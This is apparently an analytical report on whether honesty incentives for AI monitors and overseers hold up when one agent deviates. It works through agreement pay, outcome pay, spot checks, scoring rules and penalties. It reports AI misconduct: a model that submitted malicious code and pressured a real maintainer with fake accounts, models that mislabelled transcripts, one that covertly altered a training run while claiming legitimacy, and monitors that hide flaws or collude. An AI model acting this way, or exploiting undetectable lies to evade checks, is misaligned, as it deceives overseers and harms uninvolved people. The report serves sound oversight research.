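# Do honesty incentives in multi-agent AI oversight survive one deviant agent?

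## What an honesty guarantee says, and what it assumes about the other agents

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. A model may write more code than any engineer has time to read, or reach a result that few people can follow. A common approach is to use more models. In some proposals, models report on the first model's work; in others, they score one another's reports; and in debate, two models argue before a weaker judge. The developer bases rewards on the reports, scores or verdicts, and tries to design the rewards so that a model gets the highest reward by telling the truth.

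Many of these proposals come with a proof that honesty is each model's best choice. Most of the proofs assume that the other models are honest too, or at least that they pursue their rewards rationally. It is not obvious how much of the guarantee remains when one model breaks that assumption.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, invites studies of "how robust proposals are to different equilibrium concepts or modelling assumptions" in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. One open problem the agenda lists is which definitions of stable play suit AI systems, since they may be able to collude or commit to a course of action in ways that people cannot. Another is what "independent" has to mean when a proposal relies on independent models to monitor one another.

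### Agents, reports and rewards

The vocabulary comes from game theory and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules that lead self-interested people to reveal what they know. A small example is enough to explain it. A coding model has written a program in three parts, and nobody at the company has time to read it. Three other models, the monitors, each read a different part. Each monitor finds its part either sound or flawed, then files a verdict of "sound" or "flawed". The company can patch a single flawed part after release, so it holds the program back only if two or more verdicts are "flawed".

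Each monitor is an *agent*, a participant that chooses what to do. What it found in its part is its *private information*, or *type*. The verdict it files is its *report*, which may be false. A *strategy* specifies what the agent will report for each thing it might find. The honest strategy is to report what it found, and another strategy is to report "sound" whatever it finds. The *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns the three reports into a decision and rewards. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, call a mechanism "direct" if it requires each agent to report only its type, as this one does. An agent's *payoff* measures how well it does from the result. A *best response* is a strategy that gives the agent the highest payoff possible, given what the others do.

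In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) offer two interpretations of a language model's payoffs, and the mathematics is the same under both. Taken literally, a model's preferences are its training rewards, though they add that the preferences that emerge from training are often opaque. Taken less literally, a payoff is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a model's choices are stable enough, one can describe them as if the model were maximising something.

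### Three strengths of guarantee

Monitor 1's payoff is u₁(r₁, r₂, r₃; t), where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the monitors' reports and t = (t₁, t₂, t₃) lists what they really found. Monitor 1 is honest if it reports t₁. E₁ is monitor 1's expectation over what the other two found, given its own finding. Each inequality must hold for every alternative report r₁, and matching inequalities must hold for monitors 2 and 3.

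| Guarantee | Inequality for monitor 1 | Where it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nash honesty | E₁[u₁(t₁, t₂, t₃; t)] ≥ E₁[u₁(r₁, t₂, t₃; t)] | For every t₁, on average over t₂ and t₃ |
| Ex-post honesty | u₁(t₁, t₂, t₃; t) ≥ u₁(r₁, t₂, t₃; t) | For every combination of findings |
| Dominant-strategy honesty | u₁(t₁, r₂, r₃; t) ≥ u₁(r₁, r₂, r₃; t) | For every combination of findings and every r₂ and r₃ |

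*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) defines a Nash equilibrium as a collection of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by deviating. When agents hold private information, the comparison is between expected payoffs, and economists call the equilibrium Bayesian Nash. Ex-post honesty drops the averaging, so an honest report must serve Monitor 1 at least as well as any other report whatever the other monitors found, as long as they report it honestly. Dominant-strategy honesty removes that last condition, so its inequality has arbitrary reports r₂ and r₃ where the other two inequalities have the true findings t₂ and t₃. The dominant-strategy inequality therefore implies the ex-post one, which implies the Nash one.

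Three ways of paying the monitors show the difference.

*Agreement pay* gives a monitor one point for each colleague whose verdict matches its own. Suppose the quality of the three parts is positively correlated, so that each monitor thinks there is an 80% chance that any given colleague found the same thing it did. If the colleagues are honest, an honest monitor expects 1.6 points and a lying one expects 0.4. Agreement pay therefore satisfies Nash honesty, but not ex-post honesty, because sometimes both colleagues find the opposite, and then a lie would earn two points and the truth none.

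*Outcome pay* gives every monitor one point if the company's decision turns out to be right. When the other two monitors are honest, an honest report from monitor 1 gives the company the true count of flawed parts, so the company decides correctly and monitor 1 gets its point. Monitor 1 can't do better than that, whatever the others found, so honesty holds ex post. Bergemann and Morris note that this is true whenever the agents have common interests.

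Under *spot-check pay*, an engineer rereads a monitor's own part, and the monitor gets a point if its verdict was correct. Other monitors' reports don't affect the score, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The best-known mechanism with this guarantee is the second-price auction, which Hirvonen and Ranjbaran (2026) use as their opening example in *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms*. The highest sealed bid wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins, so bidding its true valuation is best whatever the others bid. But spot checks require an engineer to reread the work, and oversight uses several models precisely because people cannot reread everything.

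### What an equilibrium proof compares

A proof of Nash or ex-post honesty shows that each agent cannot gain by lying if all the others follow the honest strategy. It only compares universal honesty with cases where exactly one agent lies.

Suppose monitor 3 reports "sound" whatever it finds, and the other monitors know this. The proof shows that monitor 3 does not gain by doing this. It does not show how monitor 1 should respond, because that requires comparing monitor 1's options when monitor 3 has already departed from honesty.

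In the example the answer depends on the pay.

- Under agreement pay, a monitor that finds a flaw and reports it can now match only one colleague, and expects 0.8 points. If it hides the flaw, it is sure to match monitor 3 and has a 20% chance of matching the other monitor, so it expects 1.2. Lying has become the better choice.
- Under outcome pay, suppose monitor 1's part is sound and the other two are flawed. The company should hold the program back. If monitors 1 and 2 are honest, only one "flawed" verdict comes in, the company releases the program, and everyone gets nothing. Had monitor 1 falsely called its own part flawed, the decision would have been right and it would have had its point. Monitor 1 cannot see the other parts, of course. But a false alarm changes the decision only when monitor 2 reports a flaw, so it pays if monitor 3's part is then more likely flawed than sound.
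- Under spot-check pay, nothing changes.

Halpern's statement that "Nash equilibrium tolerates deviations by one player" means that a player who deviates alone gains nothing. The same paper lists intolerance of "faulty" or "unexpected" behaviour among the concept's shortcomings. Kalai (2023) remarks that Nash equilibrium concerns only whether some player has an incentive to defect. *Fault tolerance in large games* states that a Nash equilibrium gives no guarantees when irrational players are present, and that in general no such guarantees exist, although games with many players have some built-in resilience.

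Eliaz (2002) observes in *Fault Tolerant Implementation* that most equilibrium notions assume each player responds optimally to the others' equilibrium strategies. A player who knows that another may deviate may therefore want to abandon its own equilibrium strategy, even if no one has actually deviated. For mechanism design, Eliaz proposes the k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, in which no non-faulty agent gains by changing its strategy, no matter what the faulty agents do, as long as there are at most k of them.

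Recent theory for AI agents still uses the older form of guarantee. Bergemann and colleagues allow for models whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know, and for models that act as well as report. Their incentive condition covers the case where one agent misreports and then disobeys its instructions while all the others stay honest and obedient. They leave robust full implementation, a more demanding standard, to future work.

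An equilibrium proof also assumes that the agents will settle on the honest equilibrium when there are others. If all three monitors always say "sound", each gets two points from agreement pay, more than the 1.6 they expect from honesty, and none gains by switching. The problem remains even when honesty is an ex-post equilibrium. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, say that an ex-post equilibrium still "presumes considerable coordination on the part of the players", because the auctions they study generally have a great many such equilibria, most of them inefficient.

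### Who deviates, and why

A *deviant agent* is one that, for whatever reason, does not behave as the guarantee assumes. Economists tend to call it a "faulty agent". Eliaz describes three kinds: an agent with ordinary preferences who makes mistakes, one who belongs to a minority whose preferences nobody else knows, and a malicious one who wants to stop the designer from getting the right result.

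Monitor 3 could be any of these. It may be bad at reading code, its earlier training may have rewarded approval, or it may be shielding the model that wrote the program. Each case has different remedies. Extra monitors help against mistakes if they do not all make the same one. An agent with unusual preferences still responds to rewards, so a designer who guesses the preferences correctly may be able to offer rewards that outweigh them. A malicious agent looks for whichever report does the most damage under the rules, so protection against it requires a guarantee that holds for every possible report. Such a guarantee also covers the other two kinds of agent, which is why Eliaz adopts it. It is hard to meet, though, and a mechanism that fails it may still cope with ordinary error.

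Unusual preferences deserve more attention than they tend to get. Halpern's example is Gnutella, a file-sharing network on which sharing had drawbacks for a user and no benefit. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, yet the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Halpern suggests that the people running those hosts may have enjoyed providing everyone else's music. A designer who relied on standard payoffs would have predicted what most users did, but not the behavior of the few who kept the network going.

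Some misaligned models are not deviants in this sense. In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, the designer lists the preferences a model might have and builds rewards that give a model with any of those preferences a reason to be honest. A model, even a biased one, endangers the guarantee only if its preferences are not on the list or it doesn't respond to rewards as predicted. For their result on scoring agents against one another's reports, they assume that every agent is certain the other agents' preferences are on the list.

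Tests in July 2026 give some idea of how real models depart from intended behaviour. UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model, with its usual cyber safeguards disabled, acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

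Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the scenario in simulation and found signs of both mistake and motive in the model's attacks. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, which looks like a mistake. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A guarantee that holds only against honest mistakes would be hard to apply here, because nobody could say with confidence whether the attacks were honest mistakes.

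*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour closer to filing a false verdict than hacking is. In its simulated workplaces, some models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. In another scenario, twelve models were each given a training run to carry out for a project they had reason to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work and presented the run as legitimate in 11 of 20 attempts. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200 combined attempts. The researchers were looking for failures and had developed the scenario partly on Gemini, so the figures do not rank the models. Still, an equilibrium proof does not cover the case of one covert deviant among many agents that are not covert.

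### Three questions to ask of a mechanism

Once an agent has deviated, a mechanism can fail in three separate ways, and each calls for its own question.

When one agent deviates, the others still have an incentive to be honest if they are rewarded based on spot checks. If they are rewarded for agreement, a monitor that has found a flaw no longer has that incentive. If they are rewarded based on outcomes, the incentive depends on what the monitor believes about the parts it has not read.

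Honest incentives do not guarantee the right decision, and a false report can sometimes produce it. Return to the case in which parts 2 and 3 are flawed and monitor 3 says "sound". Under spot-check pay, monitors 1 and 2 report truthfully, so the company counts only one flawed part and releases a program it should have held back. Under outcome pay, monitor 1's false alarm would have led the company to hold it back. Eliaz therefore requires both that non-faulty agents have no reason to depart from their strategies and that the outcome remain acceptable when up to k agents depart from theirs.

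**Are the honest agents' payoffs protected?** Halpern calls a set of strategies *immune* to a given number of deviants if that many deviants cannot make anyone who follows the strategies worse off. In his example, agents sit at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No agent gains by leaving, alone or with others, so staying is an equilibrium that holds against coalitions of any size. But it is not immune to even one deviant, because a single departure reduces everyone else's payoff to 0, and the rest would then do better to leave too. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) points out that Eliaz's fault tolerance includes no counterpart to immunity, so a mechanism can be fault-tolerant in his sense and still let deviants make honest agents worse off.

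Protecting a language model's payoffs matters when they are training rewards, because those rewards shape its later behaviour. Under agreement pay, monitor 3's behaviour cuts the expected reward for truthfully reporting a flaw from 1.6 points to 0.8, while hiding the flaw earns 1.2. Training on those rewards would push an honest monitor towards hiding flaws, even if it had never detected that monitor 3 was lying.

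## When honesty can pay whatever the others do, and when it cannot

While monitor 3 was lying, monitor 1 had no reason to lie under spot-check pay but sometimes had one under outcome pay. A spot check concerns only the part of the program that monitor 1 has read. To predict its reward under outcome pay, monitor 1 would also have to know what is in the parts its colleagues have read, because the right decision about the program depends on those too.

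Economists say an agent has *private values* if it can tell from its own information how much it would gain or lose from each decision the mechanism might make. It has *interdependent values* if those gains or losses also depend on information other agents hold.

### Private values

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the item at 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins the item for 7, a gain of 3. If the highest rival bid is 12, the bidder could win only by paying 12, a loss of 2. When the highest rival bid is m, the bidder gets 10 − m by winning and 0 by losing. A bid of 10 always secures the better of the two, because it wins when m is below 10 and loses when m is above. The bidder does not need to know whether m is a rival's honest valuation, a typing error or an attempt at sabotage.

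The same reasoning shows why ex-post and dominant-strategy honesty coincide under private values. If the other bidders' true valuations affect this bidder only through their bids, another bidder's false bid of 7 has the same effect on this bidder as an honest bid of 7. Ex-post honesty makes honesty a best response to the honest bid, so it is also a best response to the false one. In symbols, agent 1's payoff becomes u₁(r₁, r₂, r₃; t₁), without t₂ and t₃, and the ex-post and dominant-strategy inequalities differ only in their variable names. Goyal and Narayanan (2021), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, treat the equivalence as immediate.

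A rival's lie can still reduce the honest bidder's payoff. If the only rival values the item at 2 but bids 9, the honest bidder pays 9 instead of 2 and gains 1 instead of 8. No other bid would have earned it more, so the lie doesn't weaken its incentive to be honest.

Even when honesty is dominant, a lie may always do just as well, because the usual definition requires only that honesty never does worse than a lie. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, study a hiring problem in which two workers tell an employer whether they are beginners or experts, and the employer sets their tasks and pay accordingly. When a beginner claims to be an expert, the higher salary exactly offsets the harder work, whatever the other worker reports, so honesty and lying are both dominant for a beginner. Yet two beginners who both lie get 4 each, instead of the 2 each they would get by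 both being honest. In the laboratory, participants moved towards honesty when they had to type a sentence such as "I am an expert" instead of choosing a neutral label, because their dislike of stating a falsehood helped to break the tie. A designer who cannot count on a model having the same dislike will want honesty to be strictly better than any lie.

### Interdependent values

*Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) describes two firms competing for the right to drill for oil. Firm 1 would make a profit of 3 on each unit of oil and firm 2 a profit of 2, but only firm 1 has tested the ground. Firm 2 needs firm 1's report of the result to work out what the right is worth to it, and gets that value wrong if firm 1 lies.

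A small auction shows how such a lie can make an honest bidder overpay. Two bidders have each run a test, with results s₁ and s₂. The item is worth s₁ + ½s₂ to bidder 1 and s₂ + ½s₁ to bidder 2. In a version of the second-price auction designed for this case, the bidders report their results, the higher report wins, and the winner pays what the item would be worth to it if its own result had been just high enough to win. If bidder 2 reports r₂, bidder 1 needs a result of at least r₂ to win, so the price it pays if it wins is r₂ + ½r₂, or 1.5r₂.

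Suppose s₁ is 10 and s₂ is 2. If both bidders are honest, bidder 1 wins an item worth 11 to it, pays 3 and gains 8. In general, when bidder 2 is honest, bidder 1 gains s₁ − s₂ by winning, which is positive exactly when bidder 1's result is higher. An honest report therefore wins whenever winning is worthwhile, so honesty holds ex post.

Now suppose bidder 2 reports 8 instead of 2. Bidder 1 reports honestly, wins, and pays 12 for an item that is still worth only 11. If it had reported anything below 8, it would have lost and paid nothing, so honesty is no longer its best response. Bidder 2 loses whether it reports 2 or 8, so lying doesn't change its payoff. The equilibrium proof rules out a gain for bidder 2, but a careless or spiteful bidder might lie anyway.

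Eden and colleagues conclude that a dominant-strategy mechanism is "hopeless" in this setting, because the auctioneer computes everyone's valuations from the corrupted report. Birmpas, Ezra and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Division with Interdependent Values*, note that after another agent lies, an agent may not even know its own true valuation. Both points concern mechanisms that use the reports to give the item to whoever values it most. If the auctioneer ignores the reports and draws lots, lies can't affect who gets the item, but the auctioneer also learns nothing from the reports.

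### Why overseers rarely have private values

Some AI oversight tasks do fit the private-value case. If several models bid for reviewing work based on how much computation each would need, each has the information it needs to bid accurately, and a lie by one doesn't change how much another would need. An auction can assign the work and keep honesty a dominant strategy.

But overseers usually share the main question, such as whether the program is safe to release. Suppose a monitor does best when the company answers that question correctly. Then whether release is good for the monitor depends on flaws in parts of the program it has not read. No monitor sees enough to settle the question, which is why the company uses several, and also why no monitor can tell on its own which decision is best for it.

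A monitor might instead want the program released regardless of its quality. It would then have private values, but the designer would need some other reward to get an honest report from it. Or the monitor might not care about the decision, only about how accurately it described its own part. That would be convenient, but it is hard to confirm. A developer can make the training reward depend on accuracy alone, but cannot be sure that the trained model's preferences will match.

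Overseers with a stake in a shared question therefore tend to have interdependent values, and mechanisms that rely on that stake can usually achieve ex-post honesty at best.

### What ex-post honesty provides, and when even that is unavailable

Ex-post honesty is still worth having because it does not depend on what the agents believe about one another's findings. Agreement pay lacks this property. If a monitor thinks each colleague has a chance p of having found the same thing it did, it expects 2p points from honesty and 2(1 − p) from lying. At the 80% assumed earlier, it expects 1.6 points from honesty and 0.4 from lying, but at 40% it expects 0.8 from honesty and 1.2 from lying. The designer would therefore have to know the monitor's beliefs to know whether the scheme works.

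Bergemann and Morris showed in *Robust mechanism design* (2005) that, for a broad class of problems, a mechanism needs ex-post honesty if it is to work whatever the agents believe. The reason is easiest to see in a direct mechanism. Monitor 1 might be certain that monitor 2 found a flaw and monitor 3 did not. The average in the Nash inequality then has only one term, so the inequality becomes the ex-post inequality for that combination of findings. A mechanism that works for every belief must therefore satisfy the ex-post inequality for every combination. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every combination, it also holds on average under any belief.

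The equivalence holds when the designer has a single target decision for each combination of findings. It also holds when payoffs are in money or something like it and the designer can set payments freely. It can fail if one agent's reward has to come out of another's, but training rewards don't have to balance in this way.

With private values, the same result supports using dominant strategies. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, reports a related finding by Chung and Ely about a seller who knows how valuations are distributed but not what buyers believe about one another. If the seller judges each mechanism by its revenue under the worst possible beliefs, then under a regularity condition no mechanism does better than the best dominant-strategy one. For interdependent values, however, Chung and Ely note in their 2019 paper that extensions of the second-price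 auction have not been shown to be as robust as the original.

A mechanism that "works for all beliefs" does not protect against deviant agents, because those beliefs are only about what the others have found. Each agent still assumes that the others will report their findings honestly, as in any equilibrium. In the auction above, honesty was best for bidder 1 under any belief about s₂, but bidder 1 still lost money when bidder 2 reported falsely.

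Even ex-post honesty is not always achievable. In another of Eden and colleagues' oil examples, the tract is worth 2s − 1 to firm 1 and 3s − 2 to firm 2, where s is the size of the reserve and only firm 1 knows it. With a small reserve of 0.75, the tract is worth 0.5 to firm 1 and 0.25 to firm 2, so firm 1 should have it. With a large reserve of 2, it is worth 3 to firm 1 and 4 to firm 2, so firm 2 should have it. But firm 1 gains more from winning when the reserve is large. Any price low enough for firm 1 to accept when the tract is worth 0.5 is a bargain when it is worth 3, so firm 1 will claim that a large reserve is small, and no payment can prevent this. The auction literature excludes such cases with a *single-crossing* condition, which requires an agent's information to affect its own valuation at least as much as anyone else's.

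Eden and colleagues show that when two bidders violate the condition by a factor of c, a mechanism with ex-post honesty can still guarantee at least 1/c of the highest valuation. In the second oil example c is 1.5, so the guarantee is two thirds. One way to achieve this is to always give firm 1 the tract, since its valuation never falls below two thirds of firm 2's. Firm 1 then has no reason to lie, because its report doesn't affect the outcome.

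Honesty is harder to secure when each agent knows more than one thing. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) consider such agents when they have interdependent values and can receive payments. They prove that, for all but exceptional sets of preferences, the only deterministic rules compatible with ex-post honesty are constant ones, which choose the same option whatever the agents report.

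The reason is that the same decision rule has to suit monitors who may weigh the same information differently. Suppose monitor 1 knows both how likely its part is to fail and how much damage a failure would do. With the other reports held fixed, the designer can attach one reward to releasing the program and another to holding it back, and monitor 1 will report whatever leads to the option it prefers at those rewards. For honesty to be best, the decision must switch exactly where monitor 1 is indifferent between the two options, which depends on how it trades likelihood against damage. But monitor 2 also cares about part 1 and may make that trade-off differently, and the switching point has to suit its incentives too. In the proof by Jehiel and colleagues, certain rates at which one piece of information substitutes for another must be the same for all agents. This requirement amounts to a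 system of differential equations that generic preferences do not satisfy.

The theorem doesn't apply to outcome pay, because outcome pay gives every monitor the same payoff and therefore the same trade-offs. This exception is fragile, since it disappears if one monitor minds false alarms slightly more than the others do. Private values are a less fragile exception, as Goyal and Narayanan note, citing a 2006 paper by Bikhchandani. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that involve chance, or rules under which honesty is only approximately best. Still, overseers of complex work will nearly always know more than one thing, and a designer can't expect their interests to match exactly.

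### Paying for accuracy against a checked truth

The most direct way to make honesty dominant is to reward an agent for how well its report matches a verified answer, rather than rely on what it wants from the decision. Spot-check pay does this for a verdict of "sound" or "flawed". An unsure monitor can say more by reporting a probability, and *proper scoring rules* reward it for reporting the probability it believes.

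Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, give the standard definition. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, whatever probability the agent believes, reporting that probability gives a higher expected score than reporting any other. The best-known example is the Brier score. Let r be the reported probability that the part is flawed, and let ω be 1 if an engineer finds a flaw and 0 otherwise. The score is −(r − ω)². A monitor that believes the probability is p expects

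p × [−(r − 1)²] + (1 − p) × [−r²] = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is largest only when r equals p. A monitor that assigns a 30% chance to a flaw has an expected score of −0.21 if it reports 0.3, −0.25 if it reports 0.5 and −0.30 if it reports 0. No other monitor's report appears in the formula. Honesty is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that an honest report has a higher expected score than any other, whatever the other monitors do. This assumes that the monitor aims only to maximize its expected score and that the engineer's finding doesn't depend on what other models say. If reports are instead scored against another model's report, the scheme becomes a form of peer scoring, which has different guarantees.

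The engineer doesn't have to check every part. Suppose the company rereads each part with probability q, whatever the monitor reports, and awards a score only for the parts it rereads. The monitor's expected score is then q times the expression above, which still peaks at r = p, so honesty stays dominant for any q above zero. But the incentive weakens as q falls. A monitor that believes 0.6 and reports 0.1 loses 0.25 on average if the company checks every part, and only 0.005 if it checks 2% of them. Dividing each score by q restores the original incentive on average, but rewards are then rarer and more extreme than if every part were checked.

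A monitor can score better by lying if the chance of a check depends on its report. Suppose engineers reread only the parts that a monitor reports as more likely flawed than not. A monitor that believes a part has a 0.6 chance of being flawed expects a Brier score of −0.24 if it reports 0.6. If it reports 0.49, nobody checks and it scores 0, the best possible. The remedy is to give every report some chance of a check and divide the score of each checked report by that chance.

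The same problem arises when the decision determines what the company can observe. If the company never releases a program, it never learns whether the program would have failed in use. According to Lovén and colleagues, Chen and co-authors showed in 2014 that honest forecasts then require the decision-maker to choose every option with some probability and to correct the scores for those probabilities. The company would therefore occasionally have to release an AI system that might do serious damage, against the monitors' advice. Rereading the code avoids the need for such releases, but only for flaws a reader can find.

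### How large a penalty has to be

If a lie brings some fixed benefit, the designer can work out what penalty would cancel it. Let G be the gain from a lie that succeeds, d the chance of detecting it, and P the penalty. If the liar keeps the gain even when caught, it expects G − dP. Lying does not pay when

P ≥ G / d.

With a gain G of 10 and a 2% chance of detection d, the penalty P must be at least 500. If a caught liar also forfeits the gain, its expected payoff is (1 − d)G − dP, and the penalty need only be G(1 − d)/d, or 490. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses the second version and adds a term for the cost of writing the report.

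| Chance of detecting the lie | Penalty needed if the liar keeps a gain of 10 | Penalty needed if it forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 40 |
| 2% | 500 | 490 |
| 0.2% | 5,000 | 4,990 |
| 0 | No finite penalty is enough | No finite penalty is enough |

The chance of detection, d, depends on both how often engineers check and how often a check exposes the lie. If engineers reread 2% of the parts and recognise a given kind of flaw half the time, d is 1% for a lie about that flaw, and the penalty needed doubles to 1,000.

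Penalties of this size are often impractical for people, who have limited wealth. In one of their multi-agent examples, Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards for AI agents as free and unbounded, since raising a training reward need not cost anything. On that assumption, a penalty of 500 is no harder to impose than one of 5. But it may be harder to learn from. With a 2% chance of detection, a model that lies 50 times has a 36% chance of never being caught, so training could reinforce lying for a while before the first penalty.

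Large penalties also hurt honest agents when checks make mistakes. If a check wrongly convicts an honest agent with probability f, the agent loses fP on average. Lying raises the chance of conviction by only d − f, so the penalty must be at least G/(d − f) to deter it. With d at 2% and f at 1%, the minimum penalty rises to 1,000, and an honest agent loses an average of 10 points per report, as much as a successful lie would have earned. If a check is as likely to convict an honest agent as a liar, no penalty can deter lying.

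The method stops working when d is zero, because the liar then expects G however large P is. Oversight has to deal with many claims for which d is zero, and the average detection rate can hide them. A company might catch 2% of all false reports but never catch a lie about a subtle flaw that its engineers would not recognise, and an agent that knows which lies are safe will tell those.

An agent can also avoid a check by producing something that nobody can evaluate. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) analyses insurance contracts that charge a company for each risky action its AI agent takes. If the agent's instruction is malformed, the software rejects it before anyone prices the risk. In one set of runs, about 36% of the model Kimi K2.5's output was invalid in this way. A contract that treats such failures as safe outcomes can reward a company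 for using an unreliable model, whenever the charge it avoids exceeds the business it loses. Chen's solution is to charge a fee for every failure. The fee is normally large enough if it at least equals the average avoided charge. The equivalent for monitors would be to count an uncheckable report as a failed check.

### An experiment with partial audits

Bańka and Chudziak tested random audits on two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Trader proposes a financial position, and the Risk Manager accepts or rejects it. For each episode, the simulation generates the Trader's true intention (hedging or speculating), the risk figures and the risk limits. In about half the episodes, the position is a genuine hedge that is within the limits by 8% or less, so the proposal alone does not show that it complies.

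In one condition, the Trader submits only its proposal. In the other, it adds a short explanation and up to four claims that the Risk Manager can check: its intention, its confidence, whether its risk is within the limit, and whether its exposure to price movements is within bounds. The Risk Manager audits each proposal with a set probability and checks between one and four of the claims. It rejects borderline proposals that come without claims. Each setting ran for 200 episodes with each of five random seeds.

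The claims greatly improved coordination. With them, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of the borderline but compliant proposals at every audit rate. Without them, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. At an audit rate of 30%, the agents' combined payoff on these cases averaged 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without.

The evidence that audits deterred lying is much weaker. At the 30% rate, Bańka and Chudziak varied the Trader's gain from approval and its penalty for a detected lie. The third column below applies their formula and generously assumes that every audit of a false claim detects it. It leaves out the cost of writing.

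| Gain | Penalty | Expected profit from a lie | Audit failure rate | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 17% | 0.0% |

The incentives favored lying in two of the three settings, but bad approvals were rare in all three. The rate also stayed below 1% when there were no audits, and so no penalties. When audits checked only one randomly chosen claim, the rate was 0.6%, although these audits caught essentially nothing. Bańka and Chudziak interpret this as deterrence by the threat of a spot check. The result fits at least as well with a Trader that seldom tried to get a bad proposal approved, or with acceptance rules that stopped such attempts from succeeding. Bańka and Chudziak also write that the Trader deceived more when temptation was high and audits were absent, but give figures for high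 temptation only at the 30% audit rate.

The experiment shows that checkable claims can be useful even when checks are rare. To test whether the penalty formula predicts a model's behaviour, one would need to take a model that readily lies when it gains by lying, and raise the penalty past the threshold. The simulation also gave the auditor perfect access to the truth, which oversight usually lacks.

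### When the agent has a stake in the decision

So far, the scored agent's reward has depended only on its score. Lovén and colleagues examine an agent that also gets a reward if its overseer approves its action. The agent reports how confident it is that the action will succeed and receives a Brier score for accuracy.

Suppose approval is worth 0.04 and requires a reported confidence of at least 0.9. An agent whose true confidence is 0.75 loses (0.9 − 0.75)² = 0.0225 in expected score by reporting 0.9 and gains 0.04, so it will inflate its report. So will any agent with a true confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. If the chance of approval instead rises one-for-one with reported confidence, every agent adds the same amount to its report, unless that would take it above 1. The amount is the weight on approval divided by twice the weight on accuracy, which is 0.02 here.

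Giving accuracy more weight reduces exaggeration, but a sharp approval threshold still leaves some agents just below it with a reason to exaggerate. In the main case Lovén and colleagues analyse, a sharp threshold is also the best rule for the overseer, which would do worse with a gentler one. They tested five predictions in 540 configurations, each time generating several answers from an open-weights model and selecting the one with the highest reward. All five predictions held, both in that model and in two more model families.

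Their model has only one agent. With several agents, the incentives of any agent with a stake in the decision also depend on the others' reports. Suppose monitor 1, one of the three monitors, has found a flaw but gains 10 if the company releases the program. The company holds the program back if at least two verdicts are "flawed", so monitor 1's verdict matters only when exactly one of the other two monitors reports a flaw. As before, monitor 1 assigns an 80% chance to each of the others having found one too. If both are honest, the chance that exactly one of them reports a flaw is at most 40%, so monitor 1 gains at most 4 on average by hiding the flaw it found. If the chance of detection is 2%, a penalty of 200 is enough to keep it honest.

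If monitor 3 always says "sound", monitor 1's verdict matters whenever monitor 2 reports a flaw, which has an 80% chance of happening. Monitor 1's expected gain from hiding the flaw rises to 8, and the penalty needed to keep it honest rises to 400. If the designer had set the penalty at 200 on the assumption that the other monitors were honest, both monitor 1 and monitor 3 would hide the flaw.

A penalty of 500 would have avoided this. It outweighs the gain from lying even if monitor 1 is certain that its verdict will decide the outcome, so lying is not worthwhile whatever the other monitors do. The designer can therefore keep honesty dominant even when an agent has a stake in the decision, by basing the penalty on the most the agent could gain from lying rather than on what it gains when the others are honest. This works only if the stake has an upper limit. If monitor 1 is protecting the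 model that wrote the program, and release is worth 100 to it, the expected penalty is only 10 and will not stop it from hiding the flaw.

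## How one false report leads honest agents to misreport

Monitor 1 hid its flaw for its own gain, but an agent can also lie with better intentions. Under outcome pay, such an agent would raise a false alarm to make up for a flaw it expected monitor 3 to conceal. This is a *corrective misreport*, a false report that an otherwise honest agent makes to offset one it expects from another agent.

Corrective misreports can set off more of them. If monitor 2 expects monitor 1 to exaggerate, it has a reason to adjust its own report, which gives monitor 1 a reason to adjust again. The chain dies out if each agent's interests depend weakly enough on what the others know. Bergemann and Morris (2009) work out how weak that dependence has to be.

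### Choosing an amount of testing

Their main example is a public good, which benefits everyone in the group once someone provides it. For the monitors, it could be extra testing before release. The company has I monitors and must choose an amount of testing, x. Monitor i has found some level of risk in its own part, θᵢ, between 0 and 1. To monitor i, each unit of testing is worth

θᵢ + γT,

where T is the sum of the risks the other monitors found. The weight γ measures interdependence. When γ is 0, monitor i cares only about its own part, so it has private values. When γ is 1, it cares about every part equally.

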